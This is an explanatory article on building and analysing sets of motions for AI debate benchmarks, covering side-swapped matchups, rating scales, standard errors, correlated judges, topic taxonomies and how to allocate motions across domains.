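# Topic coverage and diversity in sets of motions for AI debates

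## What a debate motion is and how AI debates are scored

In an AI debate, two language models take opposite sides on a contested statement, called the motion, with one arguing for it and the other against it. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads the exchange and names a winner, or a tie where the rules allow one. Researchers usually run the same models through a fixed list of motions, called a motion suite, and report how often each model wins.

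Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues (2019) built software at IBM that searches newspapers for evidence on disputed questions. Their paper, *Corpus Wide Argument Mining*, defines a motion as a high-level claim that takes a clearly positive or negative stance towards a topic and may also propose an action. In one of their examples, "We should ban the sale of violent video games", the topic is violent video games and the action is a ban. Another, "Capitalism brings more harm than good", has a topic but no action. The distinction between topics and motions matters when counting motions, because one topic can supply many of them. For example, a ban on violent video games, an age limit and a special tax would make three different debates that share only some of their arguments.

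### Two uses of AI debate

People run AI debates for two quite different reasons, and a motion that suits one of them often does not suit the other.

Some AI debates are run to rank models by debating skill. Their motions are open disputes, with neither side marked as correct. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set the model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each, and had five people rate every debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes a tournament in which every model debates every other and argues both stances. These rankings depend entirely on the judges' verdicts. If confident nonsense persuades the judges, models that produce it will rank higher, and there is no answer key to reveal the error.

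The other reason is to study oversight by testing whether debate helps a weaker judge find a truth that the experimenter already knows. Irving, Christiano and Amodei began this line of work in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where they were looking for a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because one agent's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

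Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports can now decide after following one line of argument, whereas a full comparison of destinations would have involved hundreds. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Their experiment was small and used images of handwritten digits, with no language. Agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

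Debates in natural language came later and gave less consistent results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, each pair with one true and one false statement, and assigned one to each debater. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. They did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

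Some AI debate experiments mainly measure the judge's accuracy, while rankings mainly measure which debater is more skilful. Both average results over a list of disputes that someone chose, so any imbalance in the list carries over into the results.

### One matchup, played twice

The LLM Debate Benchmark (2026) ranks models by debating skill, and its topic list includes a motion on selling location data, the record of where a phone has been. Suppose the motion is that companies should be banned from selling people's location data. Model A argues for the ban and model B argues against it. A might open with stalkers and data brokers, and B might reply that city planners and free apps depend on the trade. The debate runs to ten turns, so each model can attack the other's reply as well as its opening. The judges then read the transcript and vote.

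The two models then debate the motion again with the sides swapped. B argues for the ban and A argues against it for another ten turns, followed by another round of votes. The pair of debates is called a side-swapped matchup.

The models swap sides because one side of a motion may be easier to argue. Suppose three judges read each debate. They vote two to one for A when A defends the ban, and three to nil for B when B defends it. A benchmark that held only the first debate would record a win for A. With both debates, the matchup is a tie, and since each model won when it defended the ban, that was probably the easier side to argue.

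Speaking order needs the same care. If the side in favour always opens, swapping sides also swaps who speaks first, so the advantages of side and order both cancel when the models are compared. However, a researcher still cannot tell from the results whether the ban won on its merits or because of its place in the speaking order. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges leaned towards the second speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* covers both sequential and simultaneous debates. The researchers alternated who opened in the sequential debates, and for the simultaneous ones they presented the arguments in both orders and averaged the results.

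The score also depends on whether debates or votes are counted. The invented matchup above is tied at one debate each, but B leads by four votes to two. Neither rule is wrong, but a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

### Win rates and ratings

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of debates or side-swapped matchups that a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If model A meets model B in matchups on 60 motions and wins 30, ties 12 and loses 18, its win rate is (30 + 6) / 60, or 60%.

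Win rates become awkward when there are many models and not all of them have met. A model that wins 70% against a weak field may be worse than one that wins 55% against a strong field. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The scores of two models that never debated each other can still be compared if a chain of common opponents links them.

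Leaderboards rarely print the strengths themselves. They print ratings on a scale like the Elo scale from chess, which is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, use this scale for votes on chatbot answers and give the conversion. A model that leads by $\Delta$ points has an expected score of

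$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

again with a tie as half a win. A lead of 100 points makes the second term in the denominator $10^{-0.25}$, about 0.56, so the stronger model should score about 64%. Run backwards, A's 60% against B corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

All of this assumes the base-10 scale. Arena, the company behind a public leaderboard of chatbots, says it multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". This doesn't change the order of the models, but if the coefficients are natural logarithms, a 100-point lead predicts a score of 56%, not 64%. Readers can't convert a rating gap into a probability without knowing its scale.

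The formula also has no term for the motion. Each model gets one strength, which is assumed to hold across all topics. A model that argues brilliantly about health and poorly about trade gets a middling rating, and the exact value depends on how many motions of each kind the suite contained.

### How far to trust a win rate

A measured win rate would come out a little differently on another list of motions. The standard error is the typical size of that difference: the distance between the measured win rate and the one that an unlimited supply of similar motions would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for tests of language models in general. For results that are either wins or losses, with a win rate $p$ over $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

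$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When a contest is nearly even, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent motions. That is 10 percentage points with 25 motions, 5 with 100, and 1 with 2,500. Halving the error requires four times as many motions.

The rule of thumb gives the largest possible standard error, because scores between 0 and 1 spread most widely when they are evenly split between wins and losses. Ties reduce the spread. For A's 60 matchups, the rule gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, while the actual wins, ties and losses give 5.7. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so A's 60% score has an interval of about 49% to 71%. On the rating scale, this runs from 8 points behind B to 157 points ahead, so the two models may be equally good even after 120 debates on 60 motions.

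Counting votes instead of motions understates the error, because the votes are not independent. Three judges who read the same transcript are reacting to the same lucky example or the same blunder in turn seven. A suite of 100 motions, with two debates on each and three judges per debate, yields 600 votes. Counting votes gives an error of $0.5/\sqrt{600}$, or about 2 points, while counting motions gives $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5 points.

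They also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that pick the better of two answers, a task close to judging a debate though not the same. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) and a correlation of 0.21, which comes to about 3.5 judges. Three leading models from three different companies were far more accurate, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the corresponding figure for a panel of nine is 2.18, and all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer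 than one such item.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether counting votes separately changes the conclusions. They drew many samples of 100 answer pairs and tested each sample twice, once treating every vote as a separate observation and once treating every pair as a single observation. In the most affected subject area, 28% of samples showed a significant difference only when votes were counted separately. In mathematics, at most 2% did. The effect therefore depends heavily on the subject, and the 28% figure can't be assumed to hold for debates.

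Even if a thousand perfectly independent judges settled who won the debates on location data, the researcher would still have a result for only one motion. Finding out whether A also beats B on school uniforms requires debates on that motion. The motion is therefore the unit to count, with all the votes from its two debates combined into one score. The same caution applies to oversight experiments. Carro and colleagues analyse more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, but these all concern the same 100 statement pairs on ten technologies.

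Independence matters as much for the motions as for the judges. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading comprehension test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much. Six motions on phone tracking could be related in the same way as six questions about one passage. If so, a suite of 100 motions that includes them provides less evidence than 100 independent motions would.

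All these formulas assume, as Miller states explicitly, that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. One can almost picture that population for school arithmetic, but it is much harder to picture for disputes. Somebody thought of the location-data motion or found it on a list, rather than drawing it at random, and an author who had other interests or read another country's newspapers would have written a different suite. The standard error accounts for chance in which motions were drawn from whatever population they represent, but not for the possibility that the population is the wrong one, such as one full of technology policy when the reader wants to know how a model argues about medicine or war. Before anyone can say what a win rate of 60% estimates, they therefore need to identify the larger body of disputes that the suite samples,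 which they cannot do by running more debates.

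## Dividing debate topics into domains

A domain taxonomy is a list of subject areas, such as health, trade and education, with a rule for deciding which motions belong to each. It is the usual way to describe the disputes that a motion suite represents. Researchers cannot list every dispute, but they can list the areas in which people have disputes and count the suite's motions in each. Many taxonomies have two levels, dividing broad domains such as health into narrower topics such as vaccination. A motion on a narrow topic also counts towards its broad domain.

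### Borrowing a scheme or grouping the motions

Researchers can borrow a taxonomy from a library, an encyclopedia or a debating website. Its compilers had never seen the motion suite, so a domain with no motions can indicate a gap in coverage. But they made the taxonomy for another purpose, so some of its headings may contain nothing that people argue about.

The alternative is to start from the motions. A program turns each motion into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two motions with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

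$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A clustering program gathers motions with high similarities into groups, and then a person or a language model reads a sample from each group and gives it a name. Arena built the topic hierarchy for its chatbot leaderboard in roughly this way.

Clustering finds only topics that are already in the suite. If no motion is about mental health, no mental health cluster will appear, and the researcher will not notice the gap. Clustering is therefore a good way to learn what a large, messy suite contains, but it can't measure coverage, because that requires a list of topics from outside the suite.

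Embeddings may also group motions by wording instead of topic. "We should ban dogs in parks" and "We should ban smoking in parks" share most of their words, but only one is about health. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) provides some evidence on how far to trust embedding similarity. It used embeddings to measure how often AI debaters return to earlier arguments. Human annotators labelled 200 pairs of arguments by how much the later one repeated the earlier. The rank correlation between their labels and the cosine similarity was only 0.195, where 1 would mean the same ordering. A language model that read both arguments reached 0.553. The results also varied with the embedding model, as Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian debates looked less repetitive than English ones under one model and more repetitive under two others.

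Spotting a repeated argument within one debate requires finer distinctions than telling health from trade, so clusters of motions may still be useful despite these figures. But the figures are a reason to cluster with two different embedding models and read every motion that changes group between them.

### What 59 argument corpora cover

The most thorough test of borrowed schemes comes from research on argument corpora, which are collections of argumentative texts for training and testing software. In *Topic Ontologies for Arguments*, Ajjour, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) surveyed the topics covered by all 59 corpora they could find up to 2022. Their method would work on a set of debate motions without much change, though their results aren't evidence about AI debate itself.

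The topics came from three sources. The World Economic Forum, a foundation that brings together governments and companies, runs a website where invited experts tag news articles with 137 broad topics and 822 narrow ones. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of controversial articles, which supplied 14 broad topics and 748 narrow ones. Debatepedia, a debate encyclopedia that is no longer maintained, let anonymous users file their debates under 89 topics.

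Of the 59 corpora, 39 came with topic labels, 2,259 in all. Some labels were bare concepts ("abortion"), and others were conclusions ("We should ban partial birth abortion"), questions or commands. Ajjour and colleagues removed stock phrases such as "This house should" and words that signal a stance, such as "legalize", which left 798 distinct labels. The drawback of this step for a list of motions is that a ban on violent video games and a tax on them become the same topic.

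To match labels with topics, a search engine compared each label with the documents filed under every topic and retrieved the 50 most relevant topics at each level of each scheme. People then reviewed these candidates and accepted those that meant the same as the label or included it. A label could match several topics. "Plastic bottles", for example, went under both pollution and recycling.

| Scheme | Topics | Topics covered | Share covered | Labels with a match (of 2,259) | Average topics per matched label |
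|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatepedia | 89 | 88 | 99% | 2,141 | 2.78 |
| Wikipedia, broad | 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,647 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia, narrow | 748 | 298 | 40% | 1,560 | 1.80 |
| World Economic Forum, broad | 137 | 92 | 67% | 1,339 | 1.53 |
| World Economic Forum, narrow | 822 | 154 | 19% | 395 | 1.56 |

The same 39 corpora cover from 19% to 100% of the topics, depending on the list. A claim that a suite "covers 95% of topics" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which list and which level of it the author used. The highest figures are also the easiest to reach. One matching label is enough to cover a topic, so a few well-chosen labels can cover all 14 of Wikipedia's broad topics. The close agreement between Debatepedia and the corpora is unsurprising, because Debatepedia is a collection of popular debates and several of the corpora took their arguments from similar debating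 websites.

The 19% figure, by contrast, probably understates coverage. The World Economic Forum's site exists to inform decision-makers about industries and economies as well as global issues, so some of the 668 uncovered topics may have little to debate in them. Even so, Ajjour and colleagues found that the corpora barely covered most subjects that require expertise, such as mental health, philosophy and international security, and focused on subjects on which anyone can have an opinion. The researchers also warn that their three schemes have gaps, for instance in disputes about private life.

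The column of matched labels gives a second measure of fit by counting the labels that match a topic in each taxonomy. Only 118 labels had no match in Debatepedia, while 1,864 had none among the World Economic Forum's narrow topics. Anyone who borrows a taxonomy should run both checks, because a taxonomy, however authoritative, is wrong for a set of motions if it leaves most of them in "other".

Coverage also varied widely between individual corpora. One corpus with 150 topics covered 93% of Wikipedia's broad topics, while another with four topics covered 14%. The amount of text per topic was uneven too. In the World Economic Forum's scheme, the most frequent broad topic matched 344,345 pieces of text, about twelve times as many as the tenth most frequent, which matched 28,725.

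Ajjour and colleagues also looked for the rule used to choose each corpus's topics, but they seldom found one. One team had picked six topics to show different sides of education, and another had drawn eight at random from two published lists of controversies. Most of the others gave no criteria. From the descriptions, Ajjour and colleagues inferred that 39 corpora used topics chosen by hand, 13 used everything a source offered, usually within some period, and seven used a sample from a source. Choosing by hand tends to produce the stock controversies of Western countries, such as abortion and the death penalty. Taking a whole source brings in whatever its contributors liked to argue about, and taking more from the same source doesn't necessarily correct that.

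Matching thousands of labels by hand is slow, so they also tested whether software could assign existing topics to texts. Annotators first made 34,638 judgments about which topics applied to 104 pieces of argument. The best method for Wikipedia's narrow topics compared the words in each text with the words in the article on each topic. It found 64% of the topics that applied, and 54% of the topics it assigned were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.59 out of 1. For the World Economic Forum's narrow topics, the best score was 0.32. Embeddings did better than word matching only on Wikipedia's broad topics, but they came from BERT, a 2018 language model, and a current model would probably do better.

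Better software won't fully solve the problem of assigning texts to domains, because part of the difficulty comes from the domains themselves. The annotators often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was only 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How AI debate suites are divided

Few AI debate suites use a published taxonomy. The largest division by subject is in the LLM Debate Benchmark, the ranking whose motion on location data appeared above. A snapshot from June 2026 has 683 topics in ten themes. The largest theme has 135 topics, about 20% of the total, and the smallest has seven, about 1%. The other eight average about 68 each. All ten themes are covered by the usual standard, but a model's record on the smallest depends on only a few motions. The benchmark also classifies its topics as empirical (about what is true), normative (about what is right or good) or mixed.

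A much smaller suite has nearly as many subject areas. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Debater*, tested a system that looks up arguments from old debates before it writes a speech. They took 1,134 debates from ORCHID, a corpus of Chinese tournament transcripts, and put 1,000 of them into the system's library. Their test set has 32 others, selected to cover seven domains:

- Society and Livelihood
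- Politics and Governance
- Economy and Development
- Technology and Future
- Morality and Values
- Education and Youth
- International Relations

Thirty-two debates across seven domains average fewer than five per domain, so even if they were spread as evenly as possible, one changed verdict would shift a domain's win rate by at least 20 percentage points. A selection this small can keep one subject from dominating the test, but it can't show whether the system argues better about the economy than about schools. Li and colleagues don't attempt such comparisons, and their main results pool the seven domains.

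The list has no domain for health, the environment, crime or religion, gaps that a borrowed scheme would have exposed. Motions on those subjects can still fit under a broader heading, but counting the domains wouldn't reveal whether they were all missing. "Morality and Values" also fits poorly with the other six domains, because it describes a kind of question rather than a subject, and moral questions come up in all of them.

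Other test suites do not group motions by subject. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) introduces Agent4Debate, a system in which several copies of a language model divide up the work of research, writing and review. Its 66 test motions come from the past decade of major Chinese-language competitions and are divided by question type into fact, value and policy. Lai used 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship tournaments of 2023 to 2026 and ran each in six languages, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models as debaters. The main comparisons treat the 71 motions as a single set.

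That choice is reasonable for Lai's purpose. Lai compares each Chinese debate with the English debate on the same motion, so neither language can look more repetitive because it had more motions on one subject. If the gap between the languages varied by subject, though, the average gap would depend on the mix of subjects, just as a debater's overall rating does.

Lai sorts the arguments within each debate using labels such as causal, moral, economic and legal. These labels describe how a speaker justifies a claim and, as Lai points out, are not topical domains. A debate about school uniforms can include an economic argument about the price of clothes without being a debate about economics. If a program assigned domains based on such arguments in the transcripts, the results would depend on what the debaters chose to argue as well as on the motions, and the same motion could be placed in different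 domains when different models debated it.

### Subject and question type are separate

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* defines a fact motion as a statement or comparison about something testable, a value motion as a judgment of how good or important something is, and a policy motion as a proposal for action. These three question types don't depend on a motion's subject, as a grid of invented motions shows.

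| | Fact | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Screen time harms children's sleep | Patients' privacy matters more than faster medical research | Governments should tax sugary drinks |
| Trade | Free trade lowers wages in rich countries | Growing our own food is worth higher prices | Countries should abolish tariffs on food |
| Education | Smaller classes improve exam results | Creativity matters more than good grades | Governments should close private schools |

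The LLM Debate Benchmark divides topics into empirical, normative and mixed, which don't match categories such as "policy" and "value" one to one. For example, a ban on selling location data is a policy motion, but a debater arguing for it has to show both that the sales cause harm, which is an empirical claim, and that the harm outweighs the benefits, which is a normative one. Many policy motions probably count as mixed for this reason, so results for "normative" motions in one suite and "value" motions in another may not be comparable.

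Some weak direct evidence from AI debate suggests that question type affects rankings. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* reports 200 debates among ten competitors: seven versions of Agent4Debate built on different models, two simpler systems, and a group of human debaters counted as one. It rates each competitor separately on fact, value and policy motions. When Debatrix, an automated judge, decided the debates, the version built on GLM-4-Air came second on fact motions and seventh on value motions, while the one built on Qwen2-72b came sixth on fact and first on value. The paper's explanation is that policy debates need extensive evidence, value debates need reasoning and expression, and fact debates need some of each.

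Most of this movement disappeared when human judges read the same debates. They placed GLM-4-Air eighth or ninth on every question type, Qwen2-72b fifth or sixth, and the human debaters fourth on all three. The shifts may therefore reflect Debatrix's separate marking of sources, language and argument more than real differences in the models' abilities. They could also be due to chance, as the 200 debates give each competitor 40 on average, or about 13 per question type. The rating tables have no error bars.

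These tables reliably show only how models rank within each question type, because each set of ratings was fitted separately. Debatrix's ratings put Gemini-1.5-Pro at 1,155 on fact, 1,232 on policy and 1,075 on value, but at 1,034 overall. An average on a shared scale could not be lower than all three. The model's higher rating for policy than for value therefore doesn't mean that it is better at policy.

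If question type does matter, a suite that sorts its motions only by subject can produce differences between subjects that aren't there. Suppose a model wins 70% of debates on policy motions and 50% on fact motions, whatever the subject. A suite has 40 health motions, of which 30 are policy and 10 are fact, and 40 trade motions with the proportions reversed. The model's expected win rate is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.7 + 10 \times 0.5}{40} = 65\%$$

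on health and

$$\frac{10 \times 0.7 + 30 \times 0.5}{40} = 55\%$$

on trade. A reader would conclude that the model argues better about health than about trade, when the whole ten-point gap comes from the kind of question. With 20 motions of each type in both domains, the model would score 60% on each.

For this reason it makes sense to label every motion by both subject and question type, and to give each domain a similar mix of types. Reporting a result for every combination is much harder. Ten themes and three types make 30 combinations. Even a suite of 683 motions would have only about 23 for each, and the theme with seven topics would have two or three per type. R-Debater's 32 debates would average 1.5. A modest suite can keep the mix even and report win rates by subject and by type separately, but these rates would not reveal that a model is good at health policy and poor at the facts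 of health.

### Motions that fit two domains

A motion that care homes should give elderly residents AI companions would concern technology, health, family life and the jobs of care workers. In R-Debater's seven domains, it could go under Technology and Future, Society and Livelihood, or Morality and Values. One of the study's actual motions, on whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture, is also hard to place because it could be about society, the economy or youth.

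Ajjour and colleagues allowed several labels per item, and the average number of matches depended heavily on the scheme. Labels matched an average of 1.24 of Wikipedia's broad topics but 2.78 of Debatepedia's, whose list includes children, youth, family and parenting as separate entries. A motion about parental leave could cover several of those, so allowing multiple labels makes coverage look better than it is when domains overlap.

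Motions that count towards two domains also make results look more independent than they are. Suppose ten motions about AI in hospitals and care homes count in full towards both health and technology. If a model argues them badly, its win rate will be low in both domains, and readers will see two weaknesses, though both come from the same ten debates. Counting each motion as half in each domain avoids counting it twice in the total, but the two win rates still rise and fall together.

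A simpler arrangement is to give each motion one main domain, which is the only one that counts in the totals, and to record any others as secondary tags. A workable rule for choosing the main domain is to pick the subject a judge would have to know more about to decide the debate. For the care-home motion, the author can imagine replacing the AI companion with a therapy dog. The arguments about loneliness and staff time would still apply, which suggests health or social care, while those about recorded conversations and a machine that pretends to be fond of someone would not, which suggests technology. If the author expects the second group to dominate, technology is the main domain.

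People will still disagree about which domain some motions belong to, so it is worth having two people label the whole suite separately and publishing how often they agree. They should do this before the debates, because an author who assigns doubtful motions afterward could improve a model's record in a domain by moving a few of them. If the two people repeatedly split between the same two domains, the author should merge those domains or define them more clearly.

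### Disputes local to one country

Some motions are live disputes in only one country. Americans argue about whether to abolish the Electoral College, the body that formally elects their president, but for people elsewhere the question is a matter of general knowledge. Ajjour and colleagues left out articles on countries and people when they adopted Wikipedia's list, because the controversy about them is not universal. This makes the list cleaner, but a set of motions that follows the same rule will have few disputes about borders, constitutions or national history, which are among the most bitter.

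The other two schemes mix places with subjects. The World Economic Forum's broad topics include Viet Nam as well as water and biotechnology. Debatepedia has a topic for the United States with 306 debates and one for the "Third World" with 12. In these schemes, a motion on American gun law could go under the United States, crime or both, so the number of motions about crime depends on the author's choice.

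Country works better as a third label than as a domain. The Electoral College motion would then be labeled politics by subject, policy by question type and United States by place. An author could see that, say, 30 of 40 politics motions concern one country, which a count by subject alone would not show.

Rewording a local motion in general terms usually changes the debate. For example, "Countries should elect their presidents by direct popular vote" loses the arguments about small states and the history of the American constitution, and brings in every other country with a president. Translating a motion doesn't make it less local. Lai checked whether each translated motion kept the actor, proposed action, scope and key terms of the original, and 36 of the 355 translations were still flagged after correction and review. Those checks establish that a motion means the same thing in Arabic as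 in English. To find out whether Arabic speakers have the same dispute, know the same facts and see the same side as radical, a researcher would have to ask people in Arabic-speaking countries.

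## Setting targets for coverage and diversity

Once every motion has its labels, an author can count what a suite contains. Deciding what it should contain requires a target, and there are three properties to aim for:

- Coverage is the share of a stated list of domains that the suite touches at all.
- Diversity is how evenly the motions spread over the domains, and how unlike one another they are.
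- Representativeness is how closely the suite's mix of motions matches the mix in a stated population of disputes, such as all the bills that a parliament debated last year.

A suite can do well on one target and badly on another. Suppose an author wants to represent the disputes in readers' letters to a newspaper, and 60% of those disputes concern health, 30% crime, 8% trade and 2% religion. Here are three invented suites of 20 motions each.

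| Suite | Health | Crime | Trade | Religion | Coverage | Effective number of domains | Mismatch with the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Proportional | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 2.2 | 2% |
| Lopsided | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 100% | 1.4 | 83% |

The mismatch is the share of motions that would have to change domain for the suite to match the letters. The even suite has full coverage and the best possible spread, but it has far too few health motions to represent this newspaper. The proportional suite matches the letters almost perfectly but has no motions on religion. The lopsided suite has full coverage even though 17 of its 20 motions are about religion.

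### Measuring evenness and spread

The effective number of domains measures evenness. If $p_i$ is the share of motions in domain $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective number of domains equals the actual number when every domain holds the same number of motions, and it falls towards 1 as the motions concentrate in one domain. The proportional suite has shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.46, so the effective number is 1/0.46, or about 2.2, which is close to the value for two domains of equal size.

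The squared shares of the ten themes in the LLM Debate Benchmark add up to about 0.143, which gives 7.0 effective domains out of a possible 10. The largest theme contributes 0.039 of that sum, more than a quarter. Differences in size among the eight themes between the largest and the smallest also lower the result, which would have been 8.5 if those eight had been equal.

The effective number falls only slightly when a domain is missing. Removing the benchmark's seven-topic theme would lower it from 7.0 to 6.9, so authors should report coverage separately. The number also depends on how authors divide motions into domains. Splitting the largest theme in half would raise it to about 8.1 without changing any motions, so two suites' effective numbers are comparable only if both suites use the same list of domains.

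Equal numbers of motions in each domain don't guarantee variety within a domain, since five health motions may all be about taxes on sugar. A common measure of variety within a domain is the mean distance between embeddings, where the distance between two motions is one minus their cosine similarity and the mean is taken over all pairs. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that a mean distance can be higher for a less varied collection. They placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four identical points in each corner gave a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points evenly over the square gave only 0.71. By the same arithmetic, four motions repeated four times each could score higher than 16 different ones. An author who chose motions to maximise the mean would also select unusual motions at the edges of a domain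 and leave out its ordinary disputes.

Other measures also have faults. The distance between the closest pair drops to zero if the suite contains one exact duplicate, however varied the rest may be. The Vendi Score, which converts the similarities between all pairs into an effective number of distinct items, fell from 1.941 to 1.916 in one example when a point moved further from both its neighbours. Mironov and Prokhorenkova argue that a good measure should rise when any distance grows, penalise duplicates and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined had all three properties. They constructed two that do, but both take too much computation for practical use.

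Embeddings also tend to group motions by wording, which affects any score based on them. A low mean distance is therefore a reason to reread a domain's motions, but a high one doesn't prove that they are varied. A simple rule could provide some variety without a score, such as including at most one motion from each narrow topic. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a similar rule for AI debates on questions from a reading comprehension test, with at most one question from each source article.

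### Equal, proportional or minimum numbers

Suppose the author can afford 100 motions and still takes the newspaper's letters as the population. The next table compares three ways to divide them. Its standard errors use the rule of thumb for nearly even contests, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The last column is for a win rate in which each domain counts according to its share of the letters, $W_i$, and has $n_i$ motions:

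$$\sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2\,\frac{0.25}{n_i}}.$$

| Rule | Health | Crime | Trade | Religion | Standard error, religion | Standard error, all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 points | 6.8 points |
| In proportion | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 35 points | 5.0 points |
| At least 15 each, rest in proportion | 39 | 27 | 18 | 16 | 12.5 points | 5.7 points |

Equal numbers of motions per topic suit an author who wants to know which topics a model argues well or badly. According to *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from an online textbook on survey sampling, equal allocation ensures a minimum precision in every group but performs poorly for national estimates.

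Argument researchers have their own reason to favour equal numbers. For *Diversity Over Size*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022) built a corpus with 144 sentences on each of 150 topics. They argue that collecting ever more sentences on popular topics wastes money and makes software worse at handling new topics. One of their models reached 95% of its best score after training on only 16 sentences per topic. This evidence supports using many topics with few items each in a debate test only by analogy, because it comes from training software to find arguments.

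The weakness of giving each domain the same number of motions is that the balance of topics depends on how the list divides them. An author who lists medicine and public health separately gives health twice as many motions as one who combines them.

When the number of motions in each domain is proportional to the domain's share of the population of disputes, the pooled win rate directly estimates how often the model would win on a dispute drawn at random from that population. The usual criticism of proportional numbers is that they leave too few cases from small groups. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, a paper on survey design, notes that general-purpose surveys often aren't precise enough about the subgroups people care about. A national survey of 5,000 people still has 100 from a region with 2% of the population, but a suite of 100 motions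 has only two from a domain of that size, too few to support any conclusion about it.

A set of motions can't be matched to a census, as a population survey can, because nobody keeps a census of disputes. Letters to newspapers, parliamentary bills and questions to chatbots would give different shares for each topic, and each source reflects whose disputes get attention. A suite that matched Debatepedia's mix of topics, for example, would have about 25 motions on the United States for every one on the "Third World".

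The remaining rule guarantees each domain a minimum and divides the rest in proportion. *Chapter 3 Stratification* calls this balanced allocation. In the table, it raises the error on the overall result by 0.7 points compared with strict proportion, but cuts the error for religion from 35 points to 12.5. Statisticians can improve on a minimum picked by hand. When both domain results and the overall result matter, *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* recommends giving each kind of error a weight and finding the allocation with the lowest weighted total. In *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, the designer sets the largest acceptable error for each domain and for the whole, and a computer finds the smallest sample that meets every limit. Both methods still require someone to decide how important the domain results are.

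A minimum number of motions per domain is probably the best choice for a benchmark that publishes one overall ranking and results by domain. If the author can't defend any particular population, equal numbers of motions per domain are safer because they don't depend on population shares.

### Selecting the motions

A target sets how many health motions to include, but not which ones. Many test designers use whatever items are at hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12.3% relied entirely on such convenience sampling, while 17.1% drew at least some items at random. It gives the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger ones.

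*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) began with four topics from earlier work: climate change, gun violence, illegal immigration and racism. It replaced racism with abortion because its database of 710 questions had none on racism. Reusing topics makes results easier to compare across studies, but four topics can't represent politics in general.

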